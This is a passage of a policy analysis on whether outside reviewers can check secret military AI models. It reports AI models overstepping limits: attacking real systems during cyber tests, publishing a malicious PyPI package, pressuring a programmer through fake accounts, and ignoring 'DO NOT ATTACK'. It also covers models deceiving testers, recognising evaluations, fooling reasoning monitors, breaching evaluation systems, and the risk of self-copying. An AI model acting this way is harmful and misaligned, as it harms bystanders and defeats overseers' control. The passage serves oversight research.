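These results could be good news for armed forces. A military trainer who asks a model for an exploit does so openly and for a legitimate purpose, like the teacher in Betley's control. If the effect depends on the apparent intention, training a model on thousands of such requests might not make it misaligned more broadly.

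But this depends on the training data showing the authorisation. Suppose a contractor trains a model on recordings of past intrusions. The recordings contain the commands and the results, but not the orders that authorised the intrusions, because those orders have a higher classification. The model is then trained on thousands of break-ins with no stated reason, which looks less like the classroom case.

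Even when the model can see a legitimate reason for the work, that reason may only hide the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom data and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they put the same questions inside text that resembled the training prompts, with a mention of a class and an assurance that the purpose was legitimate, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The effect varies between models, and GPT-4o hardly showed it, at 0.3%.

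The same pattern appeared after other attempts to prevent or repair the damage, such as mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations or training on such conversations afterwards. The researchers imitated the training context by telling these models to format their answers like code.

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembles the training |
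|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on secure code | Near zero | Near zero |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 on the same mixture | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Near zero | 0.41% |

A military model trained on prompts that mention an "authorised operation" might likewise pass an ordinary safety test and then misbehave during operations, when prompts contain those words. Armed forces want a model that deceives only in the right context, but in these experiments the context limited when the models misbehaved, not how. GPT-4.1 had learned to write insecure code for classes, and when someone mentioned a class and asked about gender roles, it replied that women belong in the kitchen.

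To find such triggers, a tester needs to know roughly what the training prompts looked like. The agency knows this about its own model and could use it in testing, while an outsider with access only to the finished model would have to guess.

The experiments are small and artificial, and Dubiński and colleagues still think that presenting bad behaviour as acceptable during training can be worthwhile if developers know its limits. The results on insecure code may also not carry over to exploits. In Betley's data the assistant secretly harms the user, whereas a model that writes exploits on request harms someone else with the user's knowledge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 datasets from this line of research, in 19 domains. The domains it names range from insecure code and legal advice to sports, but include neither exploit writing nor military work.

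There seems to be no published test of a military model for emergent misalignment. The closest work is *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a study from EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for soldiers. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe, and the company's 20-billion-parameter military model answered only 3% of them. The researchers then compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that direction from the weights. The altered model answered 69.5%, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%.

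FitzGerald and colleagues want closed military models that never refuse. The Pentagon similarly proposed "minimal refusal rates" to OpenAI. A model that answers every legitimate question may be doing what its operators intend, so a lack of refusals isn't misalignment in itself. But the tests FitzGerald and colleagues describe measure refusals, military knowledge and general ability, and a model could do well on all of them and still have learned to deceive its operators.

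### Attacks on real targets during cyber tests

More direct evidence comes from accidents in 2026, when several models attacked real targets during cyber tests. Anthropic has described four incidents in which a Claude model broke into real systems. In each, the prompt described an exercise with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking.

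The worst case involved Mythos 5, which was supposed to retrieve secret data from a fictional company's computer. Instead it posted a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used a password leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. It kept writing in its reasoning that this was a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

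At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that the targets were part of the exercise. It changed its view after replaying parts of the incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. An engineer who read only the model's own explanation would probably have concluded that it had made an honest mistake.

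In July, Mythos 5 did something similar in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately left internet access on. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real programmer's public project, then created fake accounts to press him to accept it. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts by different models, according to its incident report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The institute says the attacks failed and that it knows of no real harm.

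The institute then replayed the attack with simulated tools (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). On long tasks, a model periodically works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the programmer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even after 16 edits, it kept attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three runs out of 25.

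Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. An agency that tested such a model by asking it about the rules would get the right answers but learn little about how it behaves on a long mission.

Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised. A military operator would want this behaviour, and it suggests that a model can learn the distinction between authorised and unauthorised attacks that CNAS worries about.

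None of this proves that offensive training causes misalignment. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training and could not find a single one. It also found no hidden goals and no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. The models were pursuing their assigned task and ignoring everything else their developers wanted. The incidents do suggest that offensive tasks can bring out faults that other tests miss, since Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

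Anthropic says such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack, but cyberattacks are the ordinary work of an offensive cyber unit. Anthropic also says the classifiers it ships with a later model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But those classifiers are meant to stop hacking, so an agency that wants the model to hack would probably have to turn them off or loosen them.

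### Models that recognise tests

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, as one of several ways this is happening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings. This doesn't mean the model concluded that it was being evaluated, but testers can no longer assume that the possibility won't occur to it.

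A model's awareness that it is being evaluated matters only if it changes what the model does. CNAS cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with evaluation awareness, and the model misbehaved more. Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports a similar result in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), and adds that increasing a model's awareness reduced its covert harmful behaviour.

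*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a contrary finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behave about the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But what a model says is a poor guide to what it has noticed. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that Claude Opus 4.6 could correctly identify tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. If most models that notice a test don't mention it, comparing those that do with those that don't would show little difference even if awareness strongly affected behavior. Experiments that change the awareness directly are better evidence, though they require access to the model's internals.

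Anthropic has such access to its own models. It found that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, awareness of being tested influenced at least one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

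The hacking incidents add a complication. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models which suspected an alignment test generally did not attack, but Mythos 5 thought it was in a hacking exercise and used this to justify attacking. Suspecting a test can therefore make a model look safer than it is, or make it reckless with real people because it thinks they are part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says the situation is simulated.

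### Whether a secret range looks like a test

Besides the realistic detail that insiders can add, a secret test range has the advantage that descriptions of it should never appear on the internet. Descriptions of public tests do end up there, and the next model may be trained on them.

A test range also has likely giveaways. A copy of a foreign power grid's network may have nobody logging in at eight in the morning, no half-finished emails and no outside traffic. Ranges are expensive, so an agency may use the same one for years. If it also trains models there, they could learn what the range looks like. A model trained mostly on public text may also treat any folder of top secret war plans as a sign of a test, even in real use, because such a find seems so unlikely.

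That last possibility would make tests and operations look alike, which could help testers, but Mythos 5 shows that it is also a risk. Armed forces rehearse constantly, and their exercises imitate real operations as closely as possible. A model that had spent most of its training in exercises could take a real hospital's server for part of another exercise. Operators therefore have to make sure the model doesn't mistake real systems for a range that testers have to make realistic.

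Nobody has published a comparison of how easily models recognise secret tests and public ones. The institute's researchers are probably as good at building realistic simulations as anyone who publishes, but they had to leave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the Mythos 5 attack because the model was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

Monitoring a model in use is an alternative to testing, but it has a similar weakness. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage and recklessness. They missed the PyPI attack because they accepted Mythos 5's conclusion that everything was simulated. Monitors that watched for dangerous actions and blocked them immediately did much better. On an offensive mission, though, forbidden and permitted actions can differ only in their target, so the monitor would need an up-to-date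 list of permitted targets.

### What cyber skill adds to the danger

A misaligned model that can hack might copy itself to a computer that its operators do not control. CNAS singles out this risk because the operators would then lose most of their usual ways to change the model or shut it down. CNAS expects national security agencies to face the problem early, since they are the most likely to use models with the best offensive skills. In experiments, models have already tried to copy themselves without permission.

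Whether a model could succeed depends on its access as well as its skill. A model that sorts documents on a sealed network cannot reach computers outside it, but an offensive model's job is to reach other people's computers and run code on them. The offensive model may also have the passwords and hidden footholds from its last mission.

A model with hacking skills can also attack the systems used to test it. In a report on trends in frontier AI, AISI describes a cyber test that was accidentally impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but caused no damage. A model better at hacking might not have set off the alert. Offensive work also normally includes hiding evidence of an intrusion, so a model trained for it would know how to delete the logs that an investigator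 needs.

### Evidence that newer models behave better

Some alignment training carries over to situations it did not cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, from May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test scores, but did not improve the results of separate audits. If explaining the reasons for good behaviour works better than training on examples of it, the same approach might teach a military model why it may deceive an enemy but not its own commander. Nothing public suggests that anyone has tried this.

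Recent models also stay within bounds more often. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the hacking incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The still newer Opus 5.5 did not attack in the runs that Järviniemi and colleagues analysed. In a different test, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported in November. At least part of the improvement may be real, because Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of the training.

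Test awareness makes it hard to tell how large that part is. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5's good results may partly reflect its greater suspicion that someone was testing its alignment. In Anthropic's recreation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring what either model would do on a real network.

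An agency that runs one of these models unaltered gets whatever benefit the company's training provides. If the agency has the model trained further on secret data, it would have to repeat the tests, including with prompts that look like its own operations, to find out how much of that benefit is left.

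## Whether outside reviewers find what insiders miss

An agency could run those tests itself. Bringing in an outsider puts secrets at risk, which is worthwhile only if outsiders find faults that a competent internal team misses. Nobody has published an outside review of a secret military model, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as AI companies that have let reviewers read confidential material and older secret programmes whose faults eventually became known.

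### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic says its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It also says they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company also concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

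METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk had been low in July. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities no longer holds once the model improves, so it is least useful to an agency that wants the best hacking model available.

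Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of the report because it wanted to keep them private. After reading them, METR's reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They told readers this without describing the examples, which helped keep readers of the public report from trusting the monitoring too much.

METR's review only modestly supports the idea that outsiders find what insiders miss. Anthropic's staff had already written down the examples, and METR drew a different conclusion from them. The reviewers worked only from the internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They found no hidden aim in any model.

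Earlier reviews caught plainer mistakes. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Anthropic revised its report, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raised no further objection to how the report presented the evidence, but still found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

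METR had also reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. According to METR (2026), Anthropic showed it five passages withheld from the public and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. In its review (2026), METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well the company's alignment tests could detect a problem, since models may recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's staff knew this too, but trusted the results more than METR did.

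### A public verdict on secret evidence

METR's next assessment was much more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

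METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to check each new model. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

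Anthropic had been less forthcoming in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, while in the private one it gave a central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

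The public saw METR's conclusion but little of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. AP (2026) reported the next morning that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but readers could not have reproduced that estimate.

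Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

This is a serious drawback, because experts do not yet agree on how to read such evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". Companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model would undermine human control. Cotra therefore thinks the evidence itself should be public, so that people can argue about it and develop standards.

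The November assessment partly supports her. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and its own team was not unanimous. Readers couldn't see that evidence, so they couldn't tell whether they would have sided with the minority. A cleared reviewer of a secret model would have fewer colleagues to argue with than METR had, and would lack the kind of well-established rules that let an accountant check a company's books in private.

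### Faults that came out under outside scrutiny

In the clearest recent case of outsiders finding a fault, the British institute tested Mythos 5 and found worse misalignment than Anthropic's own audits had. The institute published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic followed in October with its own investigation of the model's behaviour.

The institute was measuring how well the model could hack, not looking for misalignment. It may have found the fault because its tests allowed internet access, which Anthropic's were not supposed to do, rather than because its testers were more skilled. If so, a second team is useful even if it is no more skilled than the first, as long as it makes its own choices about how to test.

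The institute is part of a government, so outside reviewers who find faults don't have to come from universities or campaign groups. It is less clear whether an official tester would publish a similar result about its own government's weapon.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' hacking tests and found three break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth in August, after noticing a set of records the search had missed while they were collecting records to give to METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out that break-in in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that a first stage had flagged, and found no other cases as bad.

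Insiders, not METR, found the January incident, because they had to assemble a complete file for someone else. An agency would get some of the same benefit from having to hand a cleared reviewer every log of a model's missions, even if the reviewer read only a few.

But outsiders can cause accidents too. All four break-ins happened during tests that one of Anthropic's outside partners built. A secret programme that let in more testers would also have more people who could leave a connection open.

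Overseers who rely on a developer's explanation can be misled even when nobody is hiding anything. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about the company's letter to Congress, which said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later backed away from that explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A committee with no testers of its own would have had little reason to question the first explanation.

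### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Insiders sometimes catch misalignment too, and withhold a model because of it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

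*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI cancelled the model because of its own tests, even though it was in a close race with competitors. This is good evidence that insiders don't always find a reason to go ahead.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model after tests found deception is weaker evidence that internal checks are enough. A model that deceived its testers more skilfully might have passed. OpenAI also had customers and rivals who would have noticed if the model misbehaved, which gave it a reason for caution that an agency may lack. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. If an agency found deception in a secret model, the public would probably never hear of it, whether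 the agency shelved the model or went ahead.

Anthropic's record shows that a good internal team can overlook a problem for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists about the report, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other lapses that the company admitted, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a real training run and letting AI agents with access to sensitive resources run unrestricted and unmonitored.

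Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself, so insiders can find their own mistakes given time. But an agency that had been running a hacking agent unmonitored might want to find out sooner than eleven months later.

### The Drell panel

The closest precedent for a cleared reviewer of secret AI is a panel of three physicists who examined the safety of American nuclear weapons in 1990. The House Armed Services Committee appointed them while the directors of the weapons laboratories were telling Congress they were worried about several designs. Sidney Drell of Stanford University led the panel. The other members were Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, and John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and head of research at the Pentagon.

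All three had advised the government on secret matters for years, but they did not run the stockpile, and they reported to Congress rather than to the officials who did. In December the committee published their unclassified report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*.

A nuclear weapon contains conventional explosive, which squeezes a plutonium core to start the nuclear explosion. In an accident the conventional explosive may go off by itself. That happened in 1966 at Palomares in Spain, and in 1968 near Thule in Greenland, when American bombers crashed and scattered plutonium over the surroundings. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. By 1990 engineers had three main ways to make such accidents less dangerous:

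- An electrical safety system keeps stray current away from the detonators, and disables the weapon if a fire gets too hot.
- Insensitive high explosive is much less likely to go off in a crash or a fire.
- A fire-resistant shell around the core keeps molten plutonium from escaping when fuel burns.

The panel found that only about half the weapons in the stockpile had the modern electrical system, introduced in 1977, and only about a quarter had insensitive explosive. The SRAM-A missile, which had neither, had spent years on bombers that stood fuelled and ready to take off. In 1980 an engine fire burned for about three hours on a B-52 with nuclear weapons aboard at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

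Drell and his colleagues also reported on new three-dimensional computer simulations, which indicated that an accident was more likely to set off a nuclear explosion in some warheads than the laboratories had believed.

They were also worried about the Navy's new Trident II missile. Its W88 warheads used the more sensitive kind of explosive and sat around the third-stage rocket motor, whose propellant could detonate. If someone dropped the missile while loading it, the propellant might set off the warheads' explosive and scatter plutonium, or possibly cause a nuclear explosion. The Navy had accepted this design because the safer materials were heavier or less powerful, and would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

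The panel recommended modern electrical safety for the whole stockpile. It also recommended fire-resistant cores and insensitive explosive for weapons carried on aircraft. It wanted further study of the Trident before the government decided whether to redesign it.

The results were mixed. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, took the SRAM-A off alert bombers in June 1990, six months before the panel reported, and the Air Force later retired it. The military retired many other old weapons in the next few years, but it would have retired a lot of them anyway because the Cold War was ending. In 1992 Congress restricted further nuclear tests mainly to those that would make weapons safer. The Navy kept the W88's basic design, and the government again used a sensitive conventional explosive when it refurbished the warhead three decades later.

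The weapons engineers already knew most of what the panel found, so its work does not prove that outsiders see what insiders cannot. In 1974 Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the weapons' electrical and other non-nuclear parts, had formally urged the government to fit modern safety devices to older air-carried weapons or retire them. Laboratory staff had also run the new simulations. The establishment knew about many of these dangers and had tolerated them because the fixes were expensive and other priorities came first. The panel made the engineers' warnings hard for their superiors to ignore.

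### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a secret military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty that banned biological weapons, so it could not admit what the laboratory was doing and blamed infected meat instead. KGB officers took away hospital records, and doctors treated patients without knowing that they had inhaled the spores.

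Reports of an accident reached the West within a year, and in 1980 the American government publicly asked Moscow about it. Soviet officials repeated that people had eaten bad meat. In 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to present the case to scientists.

Some good scientists believed the Soviet account. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, questioned Soviet officials in Moscow in 1986 and found it plausible. He was independent and highly qualified, but he could not visit the city or see the medical records. The false account stood for 13 years, until President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused it.

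Meselson then led a team to the city. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and autopsy notes from the KGB. In 1993, they and their colleagues showed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson's team interviewed survivors and relatives to work out where each victim had been. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Farther along the same line, farm animals had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

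The people who ran Compound 19 probably knew something had gone wrong without outsiders telling them. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who heard the story second-hand, later wrote that workers had started a machine without its exhaust filter and noticed within hours. The harm from secrecy came afterwards, when doctors were not told the cause and outsiders who tried to check were deceived.

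Meselson's first verdict shows the risk of inviting a respected outsider into a secret programme on the programme's own terms. A military agency could choose which logs to show a reviewer, answer questions convincingly and then quote the favourable conclusion. Such a review could be worse than no review, because it might stop others from asking questions.

### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

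Counting these cases can't show how often outsiders catch what insiders miss. Suppose an agency's own testers find and fix 40 faults in its models, an outside panel with security clearances finds two more, and five remain undiscovered. If only the panel publishes its findings, the public will know of two faults, both found by outsiders, whether the agency's testers found 40 or none.

The bias can also run the other way, because companies have a reason to announce the faults they catch themselves. Doing so makes their testing look good, as OpenAI's decision did. No count includes the faults that everyone missed. Historians could investigate the two historical cases because the programmes were large and the accidents serious, but a secret model that failed on a single mission might leave no evidence for them to find.

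An agency could better estimate how many faults a model has by giving it to two teams that do not compare notes. If insiders found 10 faults and outsiders found eight, with four on both lists, the standard estimate of the total would be 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. The teams would have found 14 between them, leaving about six undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The calculation assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that neither team is more likely to find the faults the other found. Both teams would probably miss a fault that the model actively hid, so the true number could be much higher.

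This is also the main weakness of the nuclear precedent, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently, while a warhead responds to a fire the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it. The Drell panel could trust a correct description of a weapon's parts, but a description of a model's weights does not reveal its aims. In most of these cases, outside reviewers found weak arguments, missing records, or risks that someone had chosen to accept. The institute's test of Mythos 5 comes closest to catching misalignment in a model, but that model was not trying to hide what it did.

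Review of a secret programme can still be useful even if a cleared reviewer never catches a model lying. The reviewer could notice that an agency had left a whole set of missions out of its search for errors, or had been running agents without a monitor.

### Reviews that depend on consent

METR needs permission from AI companies to work at them. In the October review, Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, the company could turn down individual requests for information. In early 2026, METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether the companies' internal AI agents might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the work relied on good relationships with the companies, that a company could leave without the public knowing, and that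 METR had held back some unflattering claims.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

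Gyges may be too harsh about the results, since METR has repeatedly published criticism that the host company would rather have avoided. The terms also improved in October, when Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team and gave up any veto over their published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). But Anthropic could still redact most of the key evidence in November, and a company that wanted to mislead the reviewers would have had plenty of opportunity.

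An intelligence agency that invited reviewers would have the same power over them and could also withdraw their clearances. The Drell panel was in a stronger position because Congress appointed it and controlled the weapons budget.

### Independence without publicity

The cases suggest that outsiders can review secret work without publishing secrets, though people who oppose outside review of secret AI often treat it as if it meant publishing them. Drell, Foster and Townes studied secret weapon designs without publishing blueprints. METR read confidential evidence and disagreed with the company in public, but kept the details to itself. Anthropic's own risk report, by contrast, made 186 pages public, but the people whose work was under review wrote it.

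A reviewer can also check whether the secrecy is justified. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the full report with the public version and judged that the redactions were, on balance, justified. A reviewer with similar access at an agency could tell Congress whether officials had classified a failed test to protect a technique or to avoid embarrassment.

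Keeping the whole review secret would be riskier. The Sandia engineers had the clearance and expertise, and they were right in 1974, but the SRAM-A stayed on alert bombers for another 16 years. A cleared reviewer who reported only to the agency under review would depend on the same kind of superiors to act. The Drell panel could bypass those superiors, and Congress could publish the panel's conclusions.

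## Ways to check secret systems without exposing them

Congress appointed the Drell panel for a single inquiry into weapons that stayed much the same for decades. Agencies change their AI models every few months, so a useful check on them would have to be permanent, or at least easy to repeat. Governments already use some suitable arrangements for other secret work, while other arrangements exist only as proposals or research prototypes.

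| Design | Who looks | Who gets the findings | What the public learns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special access reporting | Defence committees of Congress | The same committees | Usually nothing | US law, partly lapsed |
| Standing safety board | Experts and staff with clearances | The head of the department | Recommendations, without the secrets | US law for nuclear sites, not for AI |
| Judicial commissioners | Senior judges with technical advisers | Ministers and the agency | An annual report | British law for some surveillance and hacking |
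| Classified incident register | The register's staff | Other agencies and Congress | Lessons without names or places | Proposal |
| Cleared reviewers | Experts from outside evaluation groups | Depends on their terms | A verdict, if the terms allow it | Proposal |
| Training proofs | Anyone who can run the checking software | Whoever asked for the proof | Whether one specific claim is true | Research prototypes |
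| Verification between states | Foreign inspectors | The governments in the treaty | Whether a state seems to comply | Law for some weapons, not for AI |

### Special access reports to Congress

In the early 1980s only eight members of Congress knew about the Pentagon's stealth aircraft, according to *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee calculated that spending on secret programmes rose eightfold between 1981 and 1986, much of it for the stealth bomber and a cruise missile. *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989), a briefing for Congress, reports that some members suspected officials of using special access to avoid purchasing rules or hide mismanagement. Opponents feared that new reporting rules would expose intelligence budgets and help foreign spies, and the Pentagon said it needed no new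 law.

Congress passed such a law anyway in December 1987. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 119* requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of a new special access programme and wait 30 days before starting it. The law also required annual reports describing each programme, its milestones and its costs. If the defence secretary thought a detail too sensitive for a report, he could leave it out and tell only the chair and senior minority member of each committee and defence subcommittee, at most 12 people.

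Collier is only partly right in writing that these reporting requirements are still in law. The 30-day notice is still required, but the requirement for annual reports ended on 31 December 2021, according to a note in the code. A neighbouring section, the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, also still forbids the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defence committees' access to classified programmes within their jurisdiction. Intelligence agencies must similarly notify Congress before they set up a "controlled access program", their version of special access, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*.

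Congress designed all this to control spending, so even a complete annual report could omit everything a reader needs to know about misalignment. A committee might learn that a programme cost $40 million and met its milestones, but not that its model had twice ignored an order to stop. It might not hear about a new model at all, because an agency could probably replace the model inside an existing programme every month without starting a new programme. Maroni also notes that a secret feature can be part of an otherwise ordinary weapons programme and draw on that programme's budget.

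In her Just Security essay, Deeks goes further, proposing that Congress pass a law on high-risk national security AI. It would be modelled on the covert action statute, which requires the president to approve covert actions and inform the intelligence committees. Failing that, she suggests Congress could require reports on how agencies use AI, or create a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff. Congress has not yet enacted any of these proposals.

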